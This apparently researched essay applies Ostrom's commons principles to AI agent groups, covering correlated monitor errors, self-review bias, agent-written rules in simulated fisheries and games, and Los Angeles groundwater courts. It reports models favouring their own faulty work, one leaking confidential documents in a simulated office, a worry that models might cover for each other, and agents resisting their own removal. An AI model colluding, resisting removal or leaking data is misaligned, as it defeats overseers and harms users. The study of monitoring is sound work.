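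Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models to see how often they made the same mistakes. In one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

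In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is equivalent to when its members' errors are correlated. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which a standard formula from survey statistics converts to 2.18 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). By the same measure, ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the set of questions.

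All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. A judge counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. Those people were often divided, so some of these errors are differences of opinion. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

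Comparing monitors two at a time can also hide how often the whole group fails. Suppose there are four faults and three monitors, A, B and C. Only A misses the first fault, only B the second, and only C the third, but all three miss the fourth. Each monitor misses half the faults, and each pair misses one fault in four together, as independent monitors would. But all three together miss one fault in four, twice the one in eight expected if they were fully independent. A different pattern of misses could give the same rates for individuals and pairs even if all three never missed the same fault.

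Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in real models. All 67 models he tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted 2.3 per cent. Because 17 problems is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

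These studies used exam questions and short judgments, and none had models watch other agents use a shared resource. The rates for real monitoring could be higher or lower. The safest conclusion is that an operator shouldn't multiply the miss rates of several monitors without first checking how often they fail on the same cases.

### When models judge their own work

Models can also be worse at checking their own work when they rate it straight after producing it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write fixes for software bugs and then rate whether the fixes were correct. Sometimes the model rated a fix straight after writing it, in the same conversation. At other times it saw the fix in a new conversation, as if a user had supplied it. In random pairs of one working fix and one faulty fix, the working fix got the higher rating 99 per cent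 of the time when the model rated them in a new conversation, but 89 per cent of the time when it rated its work in the same response.

The effect can be much larger in individual cases. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents. It could rate the risk of a leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 when it saw the action fresh, but as 0 when it had just taken the action itself. In another test, hidden instructions in the code led the model to write something unsafe. It was five times as likely to approve the result when it reviewed it as its own work.

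Simply telling the model that it had written the fix made little difference, and the bias was much weaker or absent when models rated work by others. A second agent should therefore judge the work better than the agent that did it, even if both run on the same model, as long as the second starts from a fresh context, though it will still have that model's blind spots.

Studies disagree more about whether models favour their own output when they choose between two answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and all of them favoured their own answers. But in *UDA* (2025) the bias ranged from −38 to +90 per cent, so some models underrated themselves. Part of any preference may be deserved. According to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), stronger models favour their own answers largely because those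 answers are better, but when their answer is wrong, they are also more likely than weaker models to stand by it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model may vote for its own wrong answer because it finds the question hard. To test for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with one from a different model. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, it isn't favouring itself. Only 10.4 per cent of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained after this correction. On a set of maths problems, for example, one large Qwen model backed its own wrong answers 54 per cent of the time, only 20 points more often than it backed other models' wrong answers.

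Most of the models in that study are old and small. The remaining bias tended to be stronger in the larger ones, so current models may show more of it.

Shared errors can also look like favouritism. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking other models' answers gives too much credit to those less accurate than itself, especially if they come from the same company. It marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, and it marks down more accurate models for correct answers that it would have got wrong. A monitor weaker than the agents it watches could therefore raise false alarms about their best work. Some researchers also worry that capable models might deliberately cover for one another, which would make their misses overlap even more.

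### Getting more out of cheap checks

A group of agents can avoid some of these problems by using models only for checks that need judgment. An ordinary program can check by counting whether an agent took 60 units when its ration was 40, and it doesn't have a language model's blind spots. Much of the ditch-riders' work was counting of this kind. The evidence on shared errors matters more for questions that need judgment, such as whether a change to shared code is safe.

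Full logs give AI agents another advantage over the villages. Villagers couldn't go back and watch past irrigation, but a monitor can reread an agent's entire record when a new suspicion arises. Srinivasan and colleagues used logs from more than 2,000 runs to find out which agents had seen harm and said nothing. A log also lets the group find out who was supposed to be checking, which helps counter diffusion of responsibility.

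Using monitors from different developers helps less than one would hope. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different developers, and keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the number of independent votes from 2.18 to 1.93. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of models on true and false statements, reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with a different way of reading the judgments it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

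Gorbett and colleagues explain this with a formula. If two monitors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of faults, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The two monitors in the earlier example each miss 20 per cent of faults. At a correlation of 0.36, they both miss just under 10 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to about 8 per cent. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each monitor misses only 15 per cent, they both miss about 7 per cent. A group that has to choose between better monitors and more varied ones may therefore do better with the better monitors. Variety still helps when quality is equal. Josef Chen found that, in that case, a mixed set of models did better than repeated answers from a single model.

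How the group combines its monitors' judgments matters too. Törnberg recommends recording each reviewer's judgment before the reviewers see one another's, so that one confident mistake doesn't spread. The group must then decide how many alarms are enough to stop an action. In the Colombian law study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. That doesn't help in an exam, where nobody knows which model to believe, but a group of agents can decide to take any single alarm seriously.

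Suppose each of the five monitors also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless changes, independently of the others. If one alarm is enough to block a change, the group blocks about 23 per cent of harmless changes. If it takes three alarms, the group blocks only about 0.1 per cent, but the share of real faults that get through rises from 10 to 13 per cent. Blocking on a single alarm makes sense where a missed fault would do serious damage and someone can deal with the false alarms easily. For a fault as minor as a small overdraft on a shared budget, blocking so many harmless changes would do more harm than catching the extra faults would prevent.

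Asking monitors about opposite claims can also reveal some of their shared mistakes, even when no one knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of such claims, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. A group of agents could ask each of its monitors, in separate conversations, whether a change keeps a restriction in place and whether the change removes it. The test can't expose monitors that are consistently wrong, though, because two monitors that both reject the true claim and accept the false one agree just as consistently as two that are right.

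## Whether AI agents make rules that work

Ostrom's third principle is that the people bound by a set of rules have a say in changing them. They know the resource, so they can write rules that suit it, and they may be more willing to obey a rule they agreed to.

Pitt's simulated agents could only choose among ready-made rules, such as a queue or a ration, but agents built on language models can write new ones. Three experiments published in 2026 let them do so in a game about contributing to a common pot and in two simulated fisheries.

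### Six players and an overseer

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared rules that agents voted for with rules that came from an outside search. Six agents, all running on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, played a public goods game for 40 rounds. Each round, each player got 10 tokens and decided how many to put into the pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the players. A player could also spend a token to take three from someone else.

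If all six players put in all 10 of their tokens, the pot grows from 60 tokens to 90 and each player gets 15. If one player keeps its 10 tokens, the pot grows from 50 to 75 and everyone gets 12.5, so the free-rider ends the round with 22.5. Each token in the pot is worth 1.5 to the group but only 0.25 to the player who gave it.

The game also had an overseer, a program that removed the poorest player every ten rounds, so four of the six players were gone by the end whatever the group did. This makes the game harsher than an ordinary commons, because a generous player surrounded by free-riders earns less than they do and may be removed next.

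Some groups played without rules. Others started without any, and every ten rounds each agent could propose up to two changes, which the group voted on without discussion. A third set of groups played under fixed rules that the researchers had found in advance by having a language model repeatedly rewrite a set of rules, building on the versions that did best in simulated games. This search produced three rules: contribute 10 tokens every round, spend one token to punish a player who gave less, and announce that you will contribute fully.

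The researchers then changed the multiplier but kept the searched rules. At 0.75, contributing loses tokens, since six players who each give all 10 of their tokens get back only 7.5 each.

| Value of each token in the pot | No rules | Rules the agents voted for | Rules from the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

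The score is half of productivity plus 0.3 times the share of players who survive, minus 0.2 times a measure of conflict. Productivity compares the average player's wealth with what it would be if everyone gave everything for 40 rounds. Since removed players stop earning, even a group that always gives everything reaches only 75 per cent of that wealth. A third of players always survive, so the group scores 0.375 + 0.1 = 0.475. The searched rules scored very close to this at every multiplier, so the agents kept giving nearly everything even when it made them poorer.

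The score doesn't show how much poorer players under the searched rules were, because it measures them against full contribution even when full contribution is a mistake. They averaged about 446 tokens at the highest multiplier and 226 at the lowest. At the lowest multiplier, voting groups averaged about 263, and a group that kept all its tokens would have averaged 300.

The voting agents could see the multiplier and wrote rules that suited it better. But the rules found by search failed because nobody updated them, not because they came from outside. A new search at the lower multiplier would probably have produced rules that didn't order agents to contribute. In Pitt's 2012 simulation, too, the outside party updated its rule less often than the members did.

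### Penalties without an enforcer

Niranjani and colleagues ran 30 voting groups, ten in this game and ten in each of two others, and none of the groups proposed that members pay to punish one another. The researchers suggest that self-governing groups are reluctant to pass sanctions against their own members.

That explanation doesn't fit the laws the groups passed. In 29 of the 30 groups, the final rules included a penalty, such as a 5 per cent cut for contributing too little. But the simulation had no official or program to apply the rules or collect the penalties, and the agents' instructions did not mention this. The agents seem to have expected someone to enforce their rules.

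Punishment may not explain why the searched rules did well, either. When each token in the pot is worth exactly 1, contributing doesn't change a group's total wealth, so every group should end with the same total unless its members punish one another. Groups under the searched rules lost almost nothing, while voting groups ended about 2.5 per cent short and groups without rules about 13 per cent short. Niranjani and colleagues list conflict as zero in all these games, but their reported scores are lower than they would be without conflict, by the amount that this much punishment would take away.

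The agents without rules apparently punished one another, while the agents ordered to punish free-riders rarely had to. The overseer may be why the agents without rules did this, since spending one token to take three from a rival helps an agent avoid being the poorest.

A simpler explanation for the success of the searched rules is that they gave a precise instruction and the agents followed it. The voting group that did best in this game required each player to contribute just 1 per cent of its wealth, or one token for a player with 100. Rerunning the searched rules without the punishment rule would show whether the threat of punishment contributed to their success.

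The searched rules again did much better than the voted ones in the game where teams gathered building materials on a grid. In the remaining game, where agents traded goods in pairs, neither kind of rule made a significant difference.

### Laws written as code

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses software to enforce every law. Its experiment takes place in the GovSim fishery, again with five agents, up to 12 rounds and a stock that doubles after each catch. Each agent now needs 7 tons a round. It can make up for a poor catch from its savings, but if those run out, it starves and is permanently removed.

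After each catch, the agents talk and can propose laws:

1. An agent writes a law as a short Python program. The law can change catch limits, fines, savings, the group's treasury, or who belongs to the group.
2. A checker runs the program on a copy of the current situation. If the program breaks a basic rule, for instance by creating fish from nothing, the author gets an error message and up to two chances to fix it.
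3. The others see a one-sentence summary and a list of what the law would change straight away.
4. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round until the group repeals it.

Rehm ran eight models from four companies five times each, with and without the power to make laws. The lake started full at 100 tons in every version, but its capacity then shrank in two of them.

| Yearly conditions in the lake | Lasting catch per round | Catch the group needs | No starvation, without laws | No starvation, with laws |
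| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plenty | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough, if the group saves early | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

When resources were plentiful, the groups with laws did better in 12 matched pairs of runs and worse in three. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time, but Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21 per cent. The benefit is therefore plausible but unproven. The effect also varied by model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5's successes rose from none in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4's fell from three to one.

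Even when the lake could supply only 28 tons, it could feed four agents indefinitely. Of their 631 proposals, 147 were to shrink the group, but the agents passed only five of those. Many of the proposals to shrink the group went further than necessary. Of the 118 whose effects included removing named members, 91 would have removed at least two, and only one of those 91 passed.

Nearly all the removal laws were impersonal. For example, an author might write that the newest members should leave, then learn from the checker who they were. In the runs without extra reasoning, authors voted for their own bill 66 per cent of the time when it removed only others, but 19 per cent when it removed the authors themselves. This is further evidence that agents can act as though they have a stake in staying, at least in a game that describes removal as the end.

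Rehm also tried three changes to the version with too little fish:

- Longer reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. All 11 successful groups had removed members.
- A treasury of 100 tons at the start also raised it to 27.5 per cent, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. If the group looks after the lake, it is short by 7 tons a round, so 100 tons would cover 14 rounds. The agents still had to pass a law to share it out.
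- Letting one agent pass laws alone raised it to 15 per cent, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

The treasury result is probably the most useful for anyone designing such a group. When the shared budget had some slack, the agents rarely had to vote on whom to remove. But nearly three-quarters of these groups still failed, so the agents often did not use the slack.

### Voting for a removal that comes later

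To find out why the removal laws failed, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and put versions of it to a new vote. When the lake falls below a threshold, the law limits catches and removes any agent whose catch and savings don't meet its needs. One version had a high threshold and would remove an agent at once, and the preview named that agent. Another had a threshold of 10 tons and would remove nobody yet. Voters approved the first version 8 per cent of the time and the second 55 per cent.

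Most of them knew what they were approving. Two-thirds of those who voted on the deferred law mentioned the removal when they explained their vote. A follow-up experiment separated the delay from the naming:

| Share of votes in favour | Victim not named | Victim named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal at once | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal later | 55.0% | 33.0% |

The delay mattered more than naming the victim, which mainly affected the named agent's own vote. When the removal was to happen later, naming the victim cut support from 54 to 15 per cent if the voter was the victim, but only from 56 to 51 per cent if the victim was another agent.

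Rehm concludes that the form of a choice affects what the agents decide more than their ethical beliefs do. Some of the difference is sensible, though, because removing a member today is a much bigger step than agreeing to remove one if the lake nearly runs dry, which may never happen. People, too, may find it easier to agree on a harsh rule before they know whom it will affect.

The popular version of the law would act too late. Fish left in the lake double each round, so a lake holding 10 tons can supply 5 tons a round without shrinking, but one agent needs 7. By the time the law removed anyone, the lake could no longer support even one agent that had no savings.

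Short notes added to the ballot also changed the votes a great deal. In a separate test with too little fish, agents accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and a note about putting their own survival first lowered it to 2.5 per cent. The duty note also promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so it was not purely an appeal to duty.

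A note requiring a documented violation and a prior warning cut support for removing another agent by 28 points, while telling voters that the removed agent would die cut it by only 10. The agents gave a lot of weight to fair procedure, which would have been familiar to Ostrom's villagers, but they did so because they had just read a note requiring it.

### Laws with bugs

Some of the laws that passed did not do what the agents that wrote them intended. One agent described its law as a "fair lottery" for deciding who should leave, but the program ranked agents by how long they had been in the group. The law passed by three votes to two and removed four of the five agents, including the one that wrote it, but the run counted as a success because no agent starved.

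Another law passed unanimously after a preview showed all five agents staying. The law recalculated the membership every round, and two rounds later it removed four of them. In a third case, agents passed a law to top up poor members' savings, but its author forgot to take the money out of the treasury, so the checker cancelled the payment whenever it came due.

The checker missed these problems because it ran each law only on the situation at the time of the vote. Also running each law on a few imagined situations, such as a low lake or a member without savings, would catch many such errors before anyone voted.

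Automatic enforcement makes these errors more dangerous than they would be in a village. Villagers can use their judgement, as the forest inspectors in Yamanaka did. A person about to expel four-fifths of the village under a badly worded rule would presumably stop and ask whether anyone had intended that. A program applies the rule as written, so a group that enforces its laws with code also needs a quick way to suspend a law.

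### Voting and copying

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026 AAMAS conference on software agents) describes agents that wrote their rules in ordinary sentences. The agents fished a shared lake and had to eat a fixed amount each round. Nobody told them how their effort affected the lake, so they had to work it out from their catches.

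A lake that has *R* fish left after the catch and can hold at most *K* gains *rR*(1 − *R*/*K*) fish each round. With *K* at 300, the gain is largest when 150 fish are left, at 45 fish a round in the rich version (*r* = 0.6) and 15 in the harsh one (*r* = 0.2).

Each agent chose an effort between 0 and 1, and could pay to punish another. At the end of each round, every agent proposed a community policy and the group voted on the proposals. The agents could also see one another's efforts and earnings, which let them copy whoever was doing well. Gupta and colleagues removed the voting, the copying or both in runs with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. A run ended when the lake collapsed or the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

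| What the agents could do | Average rounds survived |
| --- | --- |
| Neither vote nor copy | 16.2 |
| Copy only | 17.6 |
| Vote and copy | about 23 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |

The figure of about 23 follows from the average of all four versions, 21.0. Voting helped. Copying added little on its own and seems to have made things worse when agents could already vote, probably because the agent with the best recent earnings has often just overfished, so copying it spreads the overfishing.

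The average combines very different results from different models. With voting only, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds and groups of the other two models lasted 32.3. The example policies that Gupta and colleagues give for the rich lake suggest why. Both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 agents first called for the maximum effort of 1.0, assuming the lake could bear it. The DeepSeek agents had cut this to 0.6 by round 10 and kept it there. The GPT-4o agents cut it to 0.9, then to 0.8 by round 20, and reached 0.6 only by round 30.

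Taking too little could also end a run, because agents had to eat. With voting only, groups that began with selfish aims lasted 38.2 rounds on average, well above the average for all voting groups. In the full version, agents that began with public-spirited aims sometimes starved even though the lake was healthy.

Gupta and colleagues also report that cooperation faded when they switched punishment off after round 15. But they tested this only on simple programs that had numerical limits on their catch and lost nothing by punishing others. The language models could punish in every version, so the study doesn't show whether they needed punishment to keep cooperating.

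### Adapting rules and getting agents to follow them

In both Niranjani's game and Gupta's fishery, the agents adjusted their rules to conditions that nobody had planned for. This ability to adjust is the better-supported half of the case for letting agents make rules. However, the adjustment was often slow, and a group that needs 30 rounds to find a safe catch will be too late if the commons collapses in 16.

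The effect of enforcement is harder to judge, because some weakly enforced rules still worked. Agents gave up tokens round after round because a rule told them to contribute 10, and Gupta's voted policies helped even though nothing applied them automatically. But in the simulated market, a written ban on collusion had almost no effect. Precision may partly explain the difference. "Contribute 10" leaves nothing to interpret, and the detailed rule that protected the confidential file was similarly specific. However, even a precise penalty has no effect if it needs an official to impose it and there isn't one.

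Rehm's experiment shows that reliable enforcement isn't enough. The laws always took effect, but groups short of fish still failed because they voted down the laws that might have saved them or passed them too late. A human community might well do the same. Few villages would vote to expel a fifth of their members because of a bad season, and most people would think less of one that did, so the agents' reluctance to pass such laws is arguably not purely a defect.

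None of the three experiments isolates the effect of helping to make the rules, because they compare groups that made rules with groups that had no rules or different ones. To find out whether agents follow a rule more readily because they voted for it, a researcher would have to give one group's laws to a second group that had no vote, and compare how well the two complied. The evidence from student groups that chose their own fines has much the same limitation. There are good reasons to expect people to follow rules more readily when they voted for them. But an agent may follow a rule equally well whoever wrote it, in which case voting would help only by producing better rules.

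Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by starting a group with rules found by search and letting the agents amend them. Rehm's setup could enforce the rules. It is already close to the division of labour Törnberg recommends, since a person decided what laws could change and what the checker would refuse, and the agents wrote everything else. A group that began with a tested catch limit would not have to discover one while the fish stock was shrinking. The group might also vote to remove the limit, and no experiment has yet shown how often that would happen.

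### How far to trust small games

Small changes in how researchers set up such games can overturn the results. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They kept the agents' strategic personality the same but changed the format of its description. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98 per cent of the time when the format was plain and 23 per cent when it was more descriptive.

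The same change moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 points on average against four simple programmed opponents. When two such agents play each other, each responds to the other's behaviour, so a small difference can grow. The effect also grew with Claude and Gemini models, but it shrank with DeepSeek. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers can't infer from one setup how robust a result is.

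The same caution applies to simulations that run longer. In Emergence World, a simulated town where agents wrote laws that nothing enforced, outcomes ranged from stable government to the death of every agent, depending on the model. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that runs of their own version varied widely even with identical rules. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) recommends that researchers vary and test the rules of interaction, since these shape the results as much as the agents do.

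By this standard, Niranjani's experiment is the least robust of the three, because it used one model and one set of instructions. Gupta and colleagues compared voting and copying in three models, and the results varied widely by model. Rehm's finding about deferred removal is more robust, since it held in seven of eight models, but it concerns a single law.

The results that follow from arithmetic depend least on the model. Any group that obeys a fixed order to contribute will lose money once contributing destroys value. A law that takes effect only when the lake is down to 10 tons will come too late for any agent that needs 7 tons a round and has no savings. The survival rates, however, come mostly from small or older models playing short games, and a new model or a reworded prompt could change them a lot in either direction.

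## How much outside oversight a self-governing group still needs

Ostrom's long-lasting groups enforced their own rules day to day, but most had set up those rules so long ago that it is hard to tell what help they had at the start. The starting conditions are clearer in a more recent case, from the middle of the twentieth century, when water users around Los Angeles stopped competing to pump out the groundwater beneath them. They wrote their own agreements, but they used courts and state agencies at nearly every step.

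### The pumping race under Los Angeles

Cities, water companies and landowners in California were pumping water from underground basins faster than nature refilled them, and state law encouraged this (Ostrom, 1990). Landowners who used the water on their own land normally had the first claim to it. But "appropriators", mostly cities and companies that piped the water elsewhere, could gain a stronger claim by openly taking it for more than five years when there was none to spare. Nobody knew how much there was to spare, so lawyers advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend their pumping in court later.

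In Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped as much as the other 30 producers combined. It tried to negotiate a voluntary cut with them and failed. In 1937 it sued them, and the court asked a state agency to measure the basin. The agency took until 1943 and spent about $53,000. It found that the producers were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin that could sustain 21,900. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.)

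The lawsuit also meant that if the producers failed to agree, a judge would decide who had to cut back, whereas before they would have gone on pumping. Ostrom illustrates their position with rounded figures, in which users who take 30,000 acre-feet must cut back to 22,000.

| Acre-feet a year | Before the cut | Judge favours landowners | Judge favours appropriators | Everyone shares the cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
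| Landowners | 12,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 | 8,800 |
| Appropriators | 18,000 | 10,000 | 18,000 | 13,200 |

If both rulings were equally likely, appropriators would average 14,000 acre-feet by fighting in court, slightly more than they would get by sharing. But they would risk losing 8,000 acre-feet, and a full trial would be long and expensive. Within six months of starting serious talks, all but two of the 32 parties had agreed to share the cut, and one of the two joined later. In 1944 the judge made the agreement binding on everyone, including the company that never signed.

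The same users had failed to agree before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit is probably why they later agreed. But it brought both a threat and a reliable measurement, and this case can't show which mattered more.

West Basin, next to the ocean, was harder. Seawater was getting into the wells, and the lawsuit eventually involved about 500 parties. The state agency recommended cutting pumping by two-thirds, from 90,000 acre-feet to 30,000, which even supporters of a cut thought was far too much. The users negotiated a smaller cut. Nobody who signed had to cut back until producers with 80 per cent of the water rights had also signed, so no one risked cutting back alone.

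The city of Hawthorne refused to sign. By 1960 it was pumping over 2,250 acre-feet more than its share, and it saved at least $100,000 while its neighbours paid for more expensive imported water. It cut back only after a court ordered it to in 1961 and its appeal failed. The case took 18 years and cost about $3 million, about a thousandth of what it would have cost to replace the storage the basin provided.

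Users in neighbouring Central Basin learned from this and needed much less of the court's time, though they still needed the court. They hired private engineers and worked out most of their agreement before going to court, and the court approved an interim version ten months after they sued. Their case cost about $450,000.

### What the users got from the state

Mansbridge (2014), in *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons*, argues that higher levels of government often make local agreements possible. She draws four ways they do this from Ostrom's book, and the Los Angeles users relied on all of them. The state can threaten to impose a solution if the users don't agree on one. It can supply fairly neutral information, which helps because people tend to believe the facts that suit them. It can provide a place where users can cheaply negotiate an enforceable agreement. And it can help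 monitor the agreement and punish violators.

They also needed the state to recognise their right to make rules. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, Ostrom explains that groups without this recognition must rely almost entirely on unanimous agreement to change their rules, because a member who loses a vote can ask outside officials to overrule the others. A team of AI agents would have the same difficulty if any operator could cancel a decision that went against its own agent.

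Blomquist and Ostrom (1985), in *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma*, compare West Basin with a mathematical model of a fishery whose users cooperate indefinitely without institutions. Cooperation lasts in the model only because the users are identical, know everything about the fishery, and can watch one another perfectly at no cost. Each user also threatens to overfish forever if anyone overfishes even once. Real users meet none of these conditions fully, but institutions can bring them closer to doing so. With a court, for example, one user can enforce the agreement against a cheat, so the others don't have to retaliate.

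AI agents may start closer to the model than the water users did. They can exchange messages easily, and complete logs can record what each of them took. Of the state's roles, they could therefore most readily do without its help with information and negotiation. But agents working for different operators have different interests, and they would still need someone who could make an agreement binding on an operator that refused to sign.

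In each of the three basins, the court appointed a watermaster, an official monitor from the state water agency. Each year, the watermaster checks the meters and publishes how much every user has pumped. It doesn't prosecute anyone, because it wants users to see it as neutral. When the Moneta Water Company took more than its share for a couple of years, the watermaster described the company's conduct over several pages of its annual report, and the company soon began to comply.

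By the time Ostrom wrote, the three agreements had been running for a combined 107 years with very few violations. Monitoring was also cheap. In 1985 it cost $3.00 per acre-foot in Raymond Basin and $2.40 in West Basin, while groundwater was over $100 per acre-foot cheaper than imported water.

The watermaster came from outside but was accountable to the users, who paid two-thirds of its budget and could ask the court to replace it. Cox and colleagues found this kind of monitor in nearly all of the successful communities they reviewed. A group of AI agents could have a similar arrangement if several operators jointly paid for a monitor that none of them controlled.

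### When an outside rule makes things worse

Outside rules can also do harm, especially when enforcement is weak. *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999; published in *World Development* in 2000) reports an experiment with 112 people in three rural areas of Colombia. The villagers who stopped obeying a weakly enforced harvest limit earned less than they had before it was introduced.

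The villagers played in groups of eight. In each round, each player chose to spend from zero to eight months of the year gathering firewood. Gathering wood paid well but damaged the water supply for the whole group. The group did best if everyone gathered for one month, while purely selfish players would gather for six.

Each group first played at least eight rounds in silence. Nine groups could then talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five remained silent but faced a government limit of one month of gathering. Each player had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected each round and, if caught, lost 100 pesos for every month over the limit. The expected fine for each extra month was 100/16 = 6.25 pesos, too little to make a selfish player obey the limit. The fine should still have reduced selfish players' gathering from six months to five and made everyone better off.

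Before the limit, these groups averaged 4.3 months of gathering, so people were already holding back without any rule. The average fell to 2.6 months in the first three rounds with the limit but was back at 4.1 in the last three. Earnings per round rose from 403 pesos just before the limit to 537 at first, then fell to 366. The groups that could talk cut their gathering from 4.4 months to 3.5 and raised their earnings from 370 pesos to 471, and these gains lasted.

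Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the limit crowded out people's concern for the group. Before the limit, players gathered much less than the amount that would have earned them the most, given what the others were doing. By the end, players in four of the five groups were gathering almost exactly the amount that earned them the most. Earnings in those four groups fell from 373 pesos to 296. Fines explain only part of this drop, since they would have averaged less than 44 pesos per player even if everyone had gathered for all eight months.

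The fifth group obeyed the limit and earned 641 pesos a round, close to the maximum. With only five groups, one exception matters a lot. The experiment also had no groups that kept playing in silence without a limit, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

The watermaster's penalties were hardly more frightening than the ones in Colombia, but the water users had negotiated their own limits and could all see what everyone else had taken. The Colombian villagers had no say in their limits and never learned whether an inspection had led to a fine. A weak penalty may therefore do less harm when it backs a rule that people agreed to and can see others following.

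We don't know whether AI agents would react like the villagers, because an agent that never cared about the group has no concern for it to lose. But when POLIS showed agents a limit on compute, a few asked for the maximum whether they needed it or not. The risk is clearer with the people who run the agents. If a platform rarely checks usage and charges a small fine for overuse, operators may treat the fine as a price and tell their agents to pay it.

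### Team, operator, platform and law

The Los Angeles users also discovered why a group may need another level of governance above it. When West Basin users cut their pumping and Central Basin users did not, water began to flow from West Basin into Central Basin. West Basin's restraint benefited its neighbours, and neither group could solve the problem alone.

The users helped draft a state law that let residents create a new kind of water district, which could tax pumping to pay for refilling the basins. This let them manage the two basins together. The law also required a new district to check whether an existing agency could do a job before hiring its own staff. The district handled matters that crossed the boundary between the basins, and the agreements on how much each user could pump stayed in place.

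Ostrom called this kind of arrangement nested enterprises. *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) describes a related concept, polycentricity, as a system with many centres of decision, each with limited powers of its own, under a shared set of rules. Unlike a chain of command, such a system gives the lower levels real authority over some decisions. An operator that sets up committees of agents but overrules them whenever it likes has therefore not created a nested enterprise.

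For AI agents, the levels could be the team, the operator, the platform and the law. A platform here is a company that runs servers, a marketplace or another service shared by several operators' agents.

| Level | What it could decide | What would pass upward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team of agents | Rations, the order of jobs, who checks what, short suspensions | Appeals, requests for a larger budget, actions that affect anyone outside the team |
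| Operator | What the team is for, which tools it may use, when to replace or stop an agent | Disputes with other operators, incidents that harm others |
| Platform | Who may join, how much each operator may use, what goes into the shared records | Serious harm, operators that ignore its decisions |
| Law | What no group may do, who pays for damage, who may inspect the records | Problems that cross national borders |

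Suppose four operators each want 300 hours of computing time from a platform that has 1,000. If each operator gets 250 hours, its agents can decide how to ration those hours without asking anyone. But the agents can't decide how to divide the 1,000 hours among the operators, because no agent can commit its operator to taking less.

The platform could handle this as the California court did. It could publish each operator's usage and give the operators until Friday to agree. If they failed, it could impose a cut of its own choosing. An agreement could take effect once operators with 80 per cent of the usage had signed, and the platform could then apply it to the rest. The threatened cut would have to be worse for the operators than most agreements, but still one they believed the platform would impose.

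Outside oversight is least complete at the international level. Mansbridge points out that no state exists above that level, so countries have to build institutions that can do a state's work on problems such as global warming. Agents whose operators are in different countries could likewise have no single state with authority over all of them.

The modules of one AI system need fewer levels, because passing a problem upward simply means telling their designer.

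### Groups that work well at someone else's expense

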